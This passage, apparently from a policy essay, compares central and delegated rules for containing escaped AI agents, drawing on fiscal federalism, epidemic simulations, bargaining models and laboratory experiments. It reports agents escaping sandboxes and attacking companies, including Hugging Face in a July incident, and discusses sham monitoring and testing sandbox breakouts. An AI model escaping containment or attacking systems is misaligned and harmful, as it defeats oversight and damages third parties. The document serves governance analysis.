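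But a firm that may choose its own method may also choose one that does nothing. Suppose C spends 10 on a monitoring system that looks good in a report and stops no incidents. C's expected cost is 110, while A and B each pay 220, so the total is 550. If s is the chance of one such sham, the expected total under delegation is

360 + 190s,

which is less than 450 as long as s is below about 47%.

That limit is generous because it allows for only one sham. If each of the three firms might cheat independently, delegation is cheaper only while each firm's chance of cheating is below about 16%. But the figure of 450 assumes that every firm installs the prescribed method properly. Inspectors can probably check one familiar method more easily than three unfamiliar ones, but a firm can neglect a familiar method too.

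Whether firms cheat depends partly on what they expect of each other. C saves only 10 with its sham if A and B are honest, but 29 if they are cheating too. Suppose inspectors find one open violation in four but recognise only one sham in ten. A fine of 160 is enough to deter open violations, but the expected penalty for a sham is only 16, so firms will be honest if they expect honesty and will all cheat if they expect shams. If they all cheat, their total cost is 843 before any fines, which is worse than having no framework.

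Pollution regulators can avoid some of this trouble by measuring results. Oates distinguishes a technology standard, which requires a particular method of pollution control, from a performance standard, which limits what a source emits and lets it decide how to comply. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions every day, but serious AI incidents are much rarer, so a clean record is weak evidence that a firm's method works. In the example, a firm whose method does nothing has a 59% chance of starting no incident in five years. A higher body that delegates the choice of method therefore has to test the control directly, perhaps by hiring people to try to break out of the sandbox.

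If such tests reduced the chance of one sham from 60% to 20%, the expected total would fall from 474 to 398. Delegation would then beat the prescribed method as long as the tests cost less than 52.

### Which level should decide what

The general case for delegation comes from fiscal federalism, the study of how levels of government should divide their tasks. Under Oates's Decentralization Theorem of 1972, people do at least as well when each jurisdiction chooses its own amount of a service as when a central government provides the same amount everywhere. The theorem assumes that the service's benefits stay inside the jurisdiction and that the central government has no cost advantage. According to Oates, the gain from decentralizing depends on how much costs differ between jurisdictions and how strongly demand responds to price.

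Once benefits or harms cross borders, the answer changes. Oates describes three cases, in which Qᵢ is the quality of the environment in place i and eᵢ is the pollution that place i emits:

- Qᵢ = f(E), where E is everyone's pollution added together. It makes no difference where the pollution starts, as with the gases that warm the climate. A central body should set the standard.
- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Each place suffers only from its own pollution, as with local refuse. Each place should set its own standard.
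- Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ). Pollution harms the place it comes from and some other places, by different amounts. This is the most common case, and some central intervention is usually necessary.

AI incidents can fall under any of the three cases. An agent that deletes files on its developer's own test server harms only the developer. An agent that reaches the internet can attack a company anywhere, and where it started makes little difference to the victim. The July break-in probably fits the third case best, because it harmed only a few companies.

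Oates warns that in the third case the efficient solution is generally not a uniform standard. A developer that runs thousands of agents with internet access puts others at more risk than one that runs a few on a sealed network, so a good framework might demand more of it. Oates also reserves the term "meaningful decentralization" for arrangements in which local governments decide how strict the standards are. A framework with delegated details falls short of this because it delegates only the choice of method.

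The usual objection to letting jurisdictions set their own standards is that they will lower them to compete for business, in a race to the bottom. In models that Oates built with Robert Schwab, competition among local governments leads to efficient standards. But the models assume that these governments are too small to affect the national capital market, ignore how their neighbours will react, and can levy whatever taxes they need. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so the result doesn't carry over to them. Oates, in *Thinking about Environmental Federalism*, adds that there is little systematic evidence of a race to the bottom among American states, though he concedes that we can't determine from theory how large the distortions might be.

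Even when neighbours react to each other, local rules may work better than a uniform one. Oates reports a simulation by John List and Charles Mason that compared local standards with a uniform central standard for pollution that crosses borders. Local standards could do better if the jurisdictions differed a great deal and pollution was not too high to begin with. Otherwise the central standard did better.

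Delegation also lets a higher body learn from experiments, an idea that *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) surveys as "laboratory federalism". *Environmental Federalism*, also by Oates, gives the example of emissions trading, where polluters buy and sell permits. State and local governments tried various versions and discovered problems in their design. Oates doubts that the United States would have adopted its successful national programme for sulphur emissions in 1990 without that experience. A regulator could learn in the same way from developers that try different monitoring systems, but only if they tell it which ones failed.

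Economists have since complicated both sides of the argument. The working paper *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) contains cases in which larger spillovers narrow the gap between central and local decisions. This can happen when local governments spend more on a public benefit than the centre would, because their neighbours gain more from that spending as spillovers grow. Other economists have dropped the assumption that a central government must treat everyone alike and modelled the politics of its decisions instead. *Optimal fiscal federalism* reviews three such models. In one, the legislature divides spending unequally between regions; in another, by Lockwood (2001), its decisions respond too little to the benefits within each region. Central decisions are flawed in all three models, yet local ones are better only if spillovers are small enough. Spillovers from agents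 that can reach the whole internet may be too large to meet that condition.

### Bargaining when the alternative is a law

A higher body can influence the parties before it passes any rule. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models polluters that join a voluntary agreement because they expect legislation if they don't. It suggests that both sides could benefit, because such an agreement can give firms more flexibility and save the government administrative costs.

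The three-firm example shows how strong the threat has to be. Suppose there is a probability t that the legislature will impose the prescribed method, which costs each firm 150, if C stays out of the agreement. C's expected cost outside the agreement is then 100(1 − t) + 150t, or 100 + 50t. Joining costs 120, so C joins only if it thinks a law is more than 40% likely.

The threat works because the law would be worse for C than the agreement. If C expected the legislature to pass a flexible framework at 120, it could wait and never pay more than it would by joining. A and B each pay 220 while C stays out, so they would welcome either law. C may find the threat more believable if they lobby for one.

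Companies can also try to weaken the threat of a law. If publicity about modest voluntary measures led legislators to ease off just as their pressure was working, and the chance of a law fell from 50% to 30%, C would no longer have a reason to join.

Threats of legislation seem to produce imperfect agreements even in theory. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) assumes that a polluter can lobby the legislature over how strict the law will be, and that the agreement replacing the law isn't legally binding. The agreement never reaches the best outcome for society, but it is more efficient than the legislated quota. Lobbying has already influenced that quota, so the result shows little about how an agreement would compare with a well-designed law.

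In a model with several firms, some can still stay out of the agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) studies an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a target for its total emissions. It finds that a group of firms has reason to join the agreement even though the rest free-ride. The group bears the cost of meeting the target. A regulator that cared only about the industry's total might accept this, but it would work poorly for containment, because one unprotected developer leaves all the others exposed.

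*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) models a regulator that negotiates with several firms over how strict the rules will be. The firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the result, which the paper calls the "toughest firm principle". If a regulator needs every frontier developer's consent to a minimum standard, it may end up with only what the most reluctant developer will accept. A body that can impose a standard doesn't need that consent, although it may still seek it to avoid lawsuits or keep the companies' cooperation.

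### Low floors and firms that stay outside

A higher body can also set a poor standard because it listens too much to the firms it regulates, a problem political scientists call capture. Developers know more than officials about isolating and monitoring agents, so officials have to rely on them for advice. Developers can then argue for duties they already meet.

Suppose the firms persuade the higher body to require only a cheaper control, which costs 40 and stops half of the losses that start at a firm or pass from it to others. If all three firms do the minimum, each firm's expected cost is about 183. The total, about 548, is far lower than the 813 with no controls but slightly higher than the 540 that A and B achieve with their own agreement.

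A and B could keep the full control on top of the legal minimum, which would reduce the total to about 430, but they would have less reason to do so. Their agreement saves each of them 51 without the law but only about 13 with it, and meetings, lawyers and inspections could easily cost more than that. In this example, a weak minimum standard is still better than none, but legislators who expect companies to keep doing more than the law requires may be disappointed.

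Firms outside the framework can also raise costs for the firms inside it. Suppose a fourth firm, D, is in a country that the framework doesn't reach. D goes without the control and has an expected cost of 100. A, B and C obey the law and each have an expected cost of 220, because D's losses can still reach them. The total is 760, compared with 480 if D had the control too. The law also gives A, B and C a reason to leave. If C moved abroad and dropped its control, its expected cost would fall from 220 to 190, so it would gain from any move that cost less than 30.

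A government can reduce that temptation by applying the rules to every company that sells in its market, wherever the company tests its models. D would then have to adopt the control or lose its customers there. The rules would still not reach a developer that sells nothing in that market, or a foreign government's own laboratory. No legislature has authority over all countries, so those cases would depend on the bargaining described in the previous section.

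### Simulating outbreaks across forty jurisdictions

Researchers have simulated similar choices in epidemics, where one jurisdiction bears the burden of restrictions that also protect its neighbours. *Interacting Regional Policies in Containing a Disease* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2021) simulates the spread of an infection like COVID-19 among 140,000 people in 40 places. In the model, the average person has about 20 contacts, 79% of them in the same place. Each infected person stays infectious for five days and, at the start of the outbreak, infects 3.5 others on average. Tests can detect a case only after three days, and they find one in ten.

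The first simulations put a single authority in charge of everyone. When it finds one case within three contacts of the first infected person, it quarantines everyone within four contacts. In later simulations, each of the 40 places decides for itself. A "reactive" place closes down when it finds a case of its own. A "proactive" place also uses reported cases elsewhere to estimate how many infections it has not yet found, and closes down when the estimate reaches one. In some versions, four of the 40 places are lax and close down only after finding five cases of their own. The table gives averages over 10,000 runs of each version.

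| Who decides | Infections per million people | Days of quarantine per million people |
|---|---|---|
| One authority, with 5% of people ignoring quarantine | 5,138 | 6.5 million |
| 40 proactive places | 17,105 | 51.3 million |
| 36 proactive and 4 lax places | 91,887 | more than with no lax places |
| 40 reactive places | 298,911 | 131.3 million |
| 36 reactive and 4 lax places | 340,587 | slightly fewer than with no lax places |

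The single authority does best on both measures, with about one-sixtieth of the infections and about one-twentieth of the quarantine of the 40 reactive places. Four lax places make everyone worse off, especially where the others are careful. Infections rise by 14% among reactive places but become more than five times as common among proactive ones. Waiting for five cases in a population of 3,500 isn't especially reckless, so a small difference in the threshold was enough to cause this damage.

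The gap between 5,138 and 298,911 infections exaggerates the value of central command, though, because the two cases differ in method as well as in who decides. The single authority traces chains of contacts across borders, while each of the 40 places shuts down its entire population. The authority also learns who the first infected person was, which real officials may not. The largest improvement among the 40 places, from 298,911 infections to 17,105, came from looking at neighbours' figures and acting early, which required no central authority.

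A higher body could secure much of that improvement without choosing anyone's methods. It could require every party to report its cases and set a common threshold for action, which would also deal with the four lax places. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report escapes promptly and to check their own agents whenever another company reports one. In July, such a rule might have led OpenAI to its agents a few days sooner, but the break-in was already over when Hugging Face published its notice.

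Without a higher body, the careful places could cut off the lax ones with a travel ban. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that the ban works only if all the careful places take part, because any that stays open will catch the disease and pass it on. The careful places would therefore need another agreement to enforce the first.

Even a single authority struggles to contain an outbreak that is hard to detect. With no delay in testing and everyone obeying quarantine, a single authority held infections to 277 per million. A three-day delay raised this to 2,256, and letting 5% of people ignore the quarantine raised it to 5,138. Chandrasekhar and colleagues explain the danger with a simple calculation. If each infected person infects 3.5 others, there will be about 59 cases within three steps, and tests that detect one case in ten will almost certainly catch at least one. If each person infects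 only one other, there will be three cases, and the chance of missing them all is about 73%. A handful of escaped agents might avoid notice in the same way, while the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face left a lot of evidence.

Parties also have to decide how widely to monitor for incidents. Zunker, Dönges and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-mediated dynamic regulation of effective contacts de-synchronizes outbreaks in metapopulation epidemic models*, simulated 400 German counties in the autumn of 2020. People in each county reduced their contacts as intensive care wards filled up locally, within about 100 kilometres, and nationally. Information from nearby mattered more when the reductions were strong enough to extinguish local outbreaks. If the reductions could only slow the disease, giving more weight to national figures did more to delay the waves and spread them out. By this reasoning, a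 framework aimed at stopping escapes early would need fast, detailed reports from the places most likely to be hit next, and national statistics would help less.

### A government, its states and their counties

The jurisdictions of Chandrasekhar and colleagues follow fixed rules, so nobody in their simulation decides to free-ride. Jia, Mate and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control*, let the parties choose. A national government first recommends how much normal activity to allow, on a scale from 0 (a complete lockdown) to 1 (no restrictions). The states see this and make recommendations of their own. The counties see those and decide what actually happens. Each state or county tries to minimise

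κ × infections + η × restrictions + γ × (departure from the recommendation above)²,

where the three weights add up to 1. The last term stands for fines, lawsuits or loss of reputation. Because the departure is squared, small departures are almost free: allowing 0.1 more activity than recommended adds 0.01γ, while allowing 0.5 more adds 0.25γ.

Jia and colleagues compared four arrangements: the government sets a separate policy for every county, it sets one policy for all, the states may depart from its recommendation, or both states and counties may depart. Their main tests use two states with five counties each. The disease has infected 10% of people in one state and between 70% and 90% in the other.

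No arrangement can beat separate central policies for every county, because the model assumes a government that knows everything and controls everyone. Delegation is therefore more usefully compared with a single national policy. For most values of the weight that the government puts on infections, a single policy does as well as separate ones, so delegation cannot improve on it and often does worse. Delegation matches the central result only when γ is high enough, though in some cases 0.4 is sufficient.

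The exception is when the government puts a weight of roughly 0.80 to 0.95 on infections. Delegation then sometimes produces lower costs than the single national policy, and occasionally matches the separate central policies. The states in these tests put nine times as much weight on infections as on restrictions, so their priorities are closest to the government's in this range. It makes sense that delegation would work best when the parties' priorities are close to those of the higher body.

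Free-riding follows a similar pattern. When γ is near zero, the heavily infected state imposes few restrictions, since most of its people have already caught the disease, and leaves the other state to protect itself. As γ rises, the two states' policies converge. When people travel more to one state than the other and that state begins with few infections, substantial free-riding appears only if γ is below about 0.2. In a few other cases it persists at higher values of γ, particularly when infections start out high in the state that attracts the travellers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such a state may have given up rather than be exploiting its neighbour.

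Repeating the exercise with 62 counties in New York and 21 in New Jersey gave broadly similar results. New York, the more infected state in this version, free-rode when γ was low. The populations and road traffic came from real data, but the infection rates and all the weights were invented for the test, so the results aren't evidence of how the two states behaved in the pandemic.

The findings support the logic behind the fine of 39, that a moderate penalty for disobedience can change behaviour a great deal. But Jia and colleagues measure success by the national government's own weights, which biases the test towards central decisions. A state that cares more than the government does about keeping schools open will count as a failure when it acts on that preference, even if its residents are happy with the result.

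A penalty is one way to make a party take account of harm to others. *Calculus of Consent via MARL* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) simulated what happens when that concern is adjusted directly. A learning program made decisions for each of several regions, which could block incoming travel to slow a disease but would hurt the economy by doing so. The combined result improved when each program's objective gave more weight to the regions' combined welfare. Regions that could tolerate a lockdown blocked more travel so that fragile ones could stay open. Nobody can directly set how much a real government or company cares about others, which is why the size and certainty of penalties matter.

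### When the parties' interests already match

Some decisions may be safe to delegate because the parties would choose what the higher body wants anyway. In *Governance structure affects transboundary disease management under alternative objectives*, Blackwood, Malakhov and colleagues (2021) looked for such cases with a model of two jurisdictions of one million people each. An authority can vaccinate, isolate the infected, give them medication, close the border to arrivals, or ban only infected travellers. It tries to minimise either cases or deaths over one year.

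The paper compares three kinds of management. Under local management, each jurisdiction does what is best for itself and assumes the other will do nothing. Under uniform central management, one authority has to use the same control in both places. Under tailored central management, the authority can use a different control in each, so by definition this approach can never do worse than the other two.

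If at least one jurisdiction is already in an outbreak and everyone wants to minimise cases, all three kinds of management choose the same control. They prefer medication at low and moderate effort, and vaccination when they can vaccinate almost immediately. In this case, a central authority could leave the choice to the jurisdictions without a worse result.

The local and central managers no longer agree if the aim is to minimise deaths and controls operate at full strength. The local manager still chooses vaccination, while the uniform central manager chooses medication. A tailored manager may do better still by giving medication where the outbreak is and closing the border of the place that has almost no cases. Local and central choices also differ in many cases when each jurisdiction begins with a single infection. Whether a decision is safe to delegate can therefore depend on the goal,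 so a higher body has to settle its goal before deciding what to delegate.

Border controls produced the clearest conflict. If B has an outbreak and A has one case, A can protect itself by closing its border, but the closure causes more infections in B than it prevents in A. Developers may face similar choices. A company that discovers escaped agents could lock them out of its own network and do nothing more, leaving them active on someone else's machines. A framework that delegates most details might still need a firm rule for these cases, such as a duty to warn the next likely victim.

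These results depend on an unusual disease. In the model, a fifth of each population moves to the other jurisdiction every day, and the rates of death and recovery imply that about 42% of untreated infections are fatal. Blackwood and colleagues use only one main set of values and report that travel bans do less harm if immunity lasts longer. They also assign no cost to any control. Their model can therefore show that a jurisdiction might choose the wrong control, but not that it might reject the right one because of its cost, which is the central difficulty among developers.

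### Secrecy and competition

None of the three main simulations allows a party to hide what it knows. In Chandrasekhar and colleagues' model, places miss nine infections in ten but honestly report the ones they find. Jia and colleagues let each level see the recommendations from the levels above it, and Blackwood and colleagues give every level the same information. Blackwood and colleagues mention that local governments tend to under-report cases to the centre, but leave this out of their calculations.

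A penalty for missing controls could have the opposite of its intended effect if AI developers can conceal incidents. Suppose the regulator learns of missing controls only through incidents, and fines a firm 390 each time. A firm that conceals its incident avoids the fine unless somebody finds out. If that happens one time in four, the fine for a concealed incident has to exceed 1,560 before reporting costs the firm less than concealment. The regulator could instead charge a lower fine to firms that report promptly. But lowering it to 200 would reduce the expected penalty for going without the control to 20, which no longer exceeds even the smallest saving in the table of penalties. Inspections before an incident avoid this conflict, because the regulator can fine a firm for a missing control without relying on the firm to report an incident.

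The simulated jurisdictions also don't compete for customers. Suppose a firm gains an extra 40 in business by going without the control, whatever its rivals do. Each saving in the table rises by 40, so a penalty that is certain to be imposed has to exceed 79, and a fine with a one-in-four chance of detection has to exceed 316. For a frontier developer, the gain from releasing a leading model months before its rivals could be far larger than any of these figures. A fine that legislators fix in advance may become too small as that gain grows, whereas an order to stop the test or delay the release would remove the gain.

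## Laboratory experiments on agreements, penalties and minimum rules

The models so far assume that each party picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Laboratory experiments test this by giving people similar choices and paying them according to the results. The players are mostly students and the sums are small, but researchers can change one rule at a time and see its effect.

### Protection against random losses

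Kunreuther, who helped develop the baggage model, later tested a version of it on people. In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009), 520 people, mostly undergraduates, played in anonymous pairs. Each player started a game with 300 talers, a laboratory currency worth ten cents each. In every round, both players chose whether to spend 12 talers on protection, and an unprotected player could cause a loss to both. After ten rounds the game ended and the computer drew new pairs. More than half of the players played eight games.

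In one version, the losses were certain. The table gives a player's cost in talers for one round.

| This player's choice | Partner pays for protection | Partner goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for protection | 12 | 22 |
| Go without | 10 | 16 |

These costs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-firm example at a price of 120.

In the other versions, each unprotected player had a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of causing a loss of 50, 25 or 19 talers, respectively. The researchers made less likely losses larger to keep the average costs close to those in the table. After each round, some players learned what their partner had chosen, while others learned only whether they had suffered a loss.

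| Version | Share of decisions to pay for protection |
|---|---|
| Certain losses | 57% |
| Random losses, partner's choice revealed | 31% |
| Random losses, partner's choice not revealed | 35% |

A purely selfish player would never pay in any of the three, so people cooperated more than the theory predicts. But making losses random cut cooperation by nearly half. Players who faced random losses chose to pay 26% of the time when the chance of a loss was 20%, 31% when it was 40%, and 41% when it was 60%.

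That trend is discouraging for AI, where serious incidents are probably much rarer than one round in five. However, the difference between 20% and 40% was too small to be statistically reliable. At 60%, a player whose partner paid saved only 0.6 talers on average by not paying, compared with 2 talers in the other versions, so a weaker temptation not to pay may explain some of the rise. Kunreuther and colleagues left very rare, very large losses to future experiments.

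Players responded to luck as well as to their partners. Among players who had gone without protection while their partner paid, the odds of paying in the next round were 67% higher if the pair had just suffered a loss than if it had escaped one. A developer that skips a control and has no incident may likewise conclude that the control wasn't needed.

The researchers expected players to cooperate more when they could see their partners' choices, but overall cooperation did not rise. Seeing a partner's choice did make players more likely to return a favour. When losses were random, learning that the partner had paid multiplied a player's odds of paying next time by about 2.4, while players who had to deduce this from the results hardly responded to it. But players could also see when a partner cheated, which may explain why there was no overall increase. The theory of repeated games gives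 verification a large role in sustaining agreements, but in this experiment information about the other side was not enough by itself to increase cooperation.

### When protection pays only if others have it

The pairs in that experiment always had a selfish reason to go without. In the two-firm example at a price of 95, by contrast, each firm wants the control as long as it expects the other to have it. This should be the easier case, because neither firm gains by cheating.

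Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, had 95 students at the University of Colorado decide whether to buy protection against a loss that was more likely when others were unprotected. In the basic version, seven players each received 30 cents a round and might lose 24 of them. Protection cost four cents. It reduced a player's chance of a loss from 40% to 38% if nobody else had it, and from 28% to 8% if all six others did. Buying it was therefore worthwhile on average only if at least five of the other six players also bought it. The game had two equilibria, one in which everyone bought protection and one in which nobody did, and everyone was better off in the first.

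Groups reached either equilibrium in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds, and they didn't move closer to either with practice. Players who had not bought protection were about nine percentage points more likely to buy it after a loss, but no more likely to buy it after a round in which it would have been their best choice. Shafran then made both options free and adjusted the chances of a loss to keep the average payoffs the same. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10 of 100 rounds of this simpler game, but the figure fell to 4 when the original game returned. Having to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain loss apparently made coordination harder.

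Shafran also tested two subsidies. One halved the price of protection for everyone, which raised the share of players who bought it by about 26 percentage points, or almost two more people in a group of seven. A two-cent fine on everyone who went without protection would have changed the difference in cost between buying and not buying by as much as this subsidy did, so the result gives some support to a penalty that applies to everyone.

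The other subsidy in effect gave two of the seven players free protection, in the hope that the remaining five would buy it. The share of those five who did rose by only six to nine percentage points, and the increase was not statistically significant in every test. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that a small group of early adopters can lead the rest to follow, because a player in this game gained by buying protection only once five others had it, and the subsidy covered two. Halving the price reduced the number needed from five to three.

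Early movers did help in an experiment reported in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007). Groups often failed to coordinate when everyone chose at once, and did better when players could decide for themselves who would go first. Players who went later could see whether others had invested and didn't have to guess. Coordination was also more common when the largest single threat to each player was one that the player could prevent. This again suggests that sandboxes are a better subject for voluntary agreement than long pauses in training.

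### Promises and fines among equals

In theory, promises don't change what players do in a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody can enforce them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by comparing promises alone, penalties alone, and the two together.

The game involved a shared resource that people can overuse, such as a fishery. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round and could put them into the resource or into an alternative with a fixed return. The group earned most if the players put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Selfish players would put in 64 and earn 39% of the best possible return. When players could fine each other, they had to pay a fee to do so. A session lasted up to an hour and a half and paid $15 to $25.

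*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports the results of this series of experiments. The results below are for players with 25 tokens, who had the most to gain by cheating.

| Rules | Return, as a share of the best possible | Return after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | no fines |
| One discussion | 55% | no fines |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | no fines |
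| Fines, no talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% |

A single conversation more than doubled the return, even though nobody could enforce the players' agreement. An earlier paper, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998), puts the return without talking at minus 3%, which would make the improvement even larger.

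Talking did more than help players find the best plan. Ostrom describes a similar experiment by Moir, who simply told players the best plan, and their behaviour changed for only one round. By talking, players could also make promises, learn to trust each other and complain when somebody broke the agreement. They complained to the whole group because they could see that somebody had cheated but not who. If this carries over to companies, regular meetings between developers may achieve something that a published list of good practices does not.

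Players kept their promises less reliably when the temptation to break them was greater. Those with 10 tokens who could talk before every round earned 99% of the best possible return, compared with 73% for those with 25 tokens. Players with 25 tokens broke their agreements 13% of the time if they could talk before every round, and 25% of the time if they could talk only once.

When players couldn't talk to each other, fines did almost no good, because fining cost more than it gained. Players fined each other more than the theory predicts, mostly to punish heavy users, though some seem to have been taking revenge on people they suspected of fining them. In a later experiment with a similar resource, Cason and Gangadharan's *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016) found that letting players punish each other didn't increase cooperation, but non-binding agreements did.

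These results are weak evidence against fines imposed by a regulator and stronger evidence against relying on developers to punish each other. The players in both experiments acted on their own anger and suspicion, and they paid for every punishment themselves. A regulator, by contrast, can announce in advance what it will punish and by how much.

### A danger line that nobody can locate

With some dangers, the parties are safe until they cross a threshold, and then they suffer a disaster. Whether they cooperate can depend on whether they know where the threshold is.

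Suppose ten developers will each lose 1,000 in a disaster unless together they take 100 safety measures, which cost 20 each. If the other nine have taken 90, the tenth has a strong selfish reason to take the last ten, because spending 200 saves it from losing 1,000.

Now suppose that the number of measures needed could be anything from 51 to 150, with each number equally likely. One more measure reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is worth 10 to the developer that takes it and 100 to all ten together, but it costs 20, so no developer takes it. The disaster then happens and each developer loses 1,000, although 150 measures would have prevented it at a cost of 300 each.

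Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of players who had to avoid a dangerous change in the climate. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the location of the threshold for that change, but uncertainty about how much damage the change would do made little difference. A later article, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports the same pattern across several experiments. Groups usually stay on the safe side of the threshold when they know where it is, and almost always cross it when they don't. Even so, an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

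The amount of uncertainty also matters. In the example, each measure is worth exactly what it costs if there are 50 equally likely values for the number of measures needed. Cooperation can hold with fewer possible values but breaks down with more. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for such a dividing line and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it. Better science could therefore change the outcome greatly if it reduced uncertainty enough to cross that line, but hardly at all otherwise. Another experiment suggests that groups cope better with an uncertain threshold when members signal early that they are willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

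Nobody knows how much isolation or monitoring is enough to prevent a disastrous AI incident, or whether there is any such threshold. Developers that agree on the danger may therefore still fail to act on it. A higher body can set a legal threshold that everyone knows, although it can't remove the scientific uncertainty. A developer that falls one measure short of the legal threshold faces the full penalty, whatever the true danger is.

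### Rules that players choose and rules imposed on them

The three-firm example predicts that A and B will keep their agreement after C leaves, because they would lose by ending it. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of four decide whether to create an organisation that would make its members contribute fully to a common benefit. Players first chose whether to join, and those who joined then had to agree unanimously to set the organisation up. Groups created organisations and gained from them, but usually only when all four players had joined. Many players preferred having no organisation to having one that let somebody free-ride.

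This changes the earlier prediction in two ways. C has less reason to leave if it expects A and B to abandon the agreement out of resentment, so the threat that looked empty in theory becomes believable. But if C stays out anyway, the group loses the partial benefit that A and B could have had. Companies may be less willing than students to accept losses out of resentment, though an executive might still find it hard to defend an expensive pause to shareholders while a rival carries on.

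In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) had groups vote between formal penalties, which applied automatically but cost money to set up, and informal ones, in which players punished each other. Groups chose informal penalties surprisingly often and used them well, especially when formal ones were expensive. Informal penalties, and formal ones too weak to deter a selfish player, both worked better when the group had voted for them.

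Ostrom's results are similar. After a discussion, groups that voted for fines kept 90% of the best possible return, while groups that had fines imposed by the researchers kept 67%. The gap probably overstates the effect of voting, because groups willing to adopt fines may be more cooperative to begin with. It is still a reason for a legislature to consult developers before setting penalties, though, given the theory of capture, the legislature should be careful about how far it follows their advice.

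Experiments have also tested for what economists call crowding out, in which a legal minimum leads people to cut back on what they were doing voluntarily, as A and B might in the three-firm example. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, used a game in which even a selfish player would contribute something to the common benefit. Players in some groups had to contribute a set amount, which was less than a selfish player would have given anyway, and could add to it.

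Standard theory predicts that such a rule will leave total contributions unchanged, because players will cut their voluntary contributions by exactly the compulsory amount. In the experiment, they cut them by only about 71% of that amount, so every 10 tokens of compulsory contributions added about 3 to the total.

Whether that is a good result depends on who was contributing beforehand. C was never going to contribute, so a minimum requirement has no voluntary effort to crowd out, and all the protection it adds is new. For A and B, Andreoni's result suggests that the requirement still adds some protection overall, but less than a regulator would estimate by adding the new duty to what they already do.

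### From students to companies and governments

The sums in these experiments are tiny. Kunreuther and colleagues paid only one pair per session for only one of its games, on top of a fee of $8 to $12 that everybody received. In a session with five pairs and eight games, spending 12 talers on protection therefore cost a player three cents on average. People may be more generous or careless with three cents than a company would be with a delayed product launch. In Ostrom's comparison between 10 and 25 tokens, promises held less well as the gains from cheating grew, which suggests that small stakes make cooperation look easier than it is. Developers could therefore probably expect less cooperation from their own talks than these experiments found after a conversation.

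Most of these games also give every player the same costs and influence, whereas frontier developers differ in both. In one experiment, players could have earned the most by contributing unequally, but most groups agreed on roughly equal contributions and earned much less than the maximum. Developers might similarly settle on identical duties because they look fair, even when some need stricter controls than others.

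Cheating is much easier to see in the experiments than in practice. When Ostrom's players could fine each other, the computer showed what each anonymous player had done in every round, at no cost and without error, whereas competing developers have no comparable record of each other's actions.

When nobody can identify who cheated, an authority can punish the whole group, for example by tightening the rules for every developer after one of them causes an incident. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* notes that researchers consider this less effective than punishing individuals, because people usually see it as unfair and become less willing to cooperate voluntarily. This is another argument for inspecting developers' controls before an incident.

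The experiments also barely test the central feature of a framework with delegated details, which is the freedom to choose how to meet a duty. Players decide whether to contribute, or how much, but they can't choose between methods of protection that work differently or install a sham safeguard that fools an inspector. The evidence therefore bears more on penalties and minimum duties than on that freedom.

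Outside the laboratory, Ostrom finds many cases in which local groups did well when free to make their own rules. She cites a study by Lam of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers' crude systems of mud, rock and timber produced higher yields than modern concrete and iron ones run by national agencies. Farmers who share a canal know their own land and can watch one another, advantages that AI developers lack. Ostrom recommends overlapping levels of authority rather than leaving local groups entirely to themselves. Local users would work out their own rules, while larger bodies would settle conflicts, gather scientific knowledge and monitor how well the local arrangements perform.

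## The record of other hazardous industries

Unlike the players in the laboratory, who could decide only whether to protect one another, companies in hazardous industries also choose how, often under rules they share with competitors. Some of these rules have much more public authority behind them than others. American chemical makers adopted a code with almost no penalties, while stockbrokers can't deal with the public unless they belong to a body that a federal agency supervises.

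### A code without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company therefore had a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful too.

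In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. It told companies what to organise without specifying the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it set its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper.

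Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that ignored the code but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Some scholars expected informal peer pressure to be enough without formal penalties. Executives might be embarrassed to report poor progress to their peers, and weak companies could learn from strong ones. Others expected bad performers to join because membership would make them look like everybody else.

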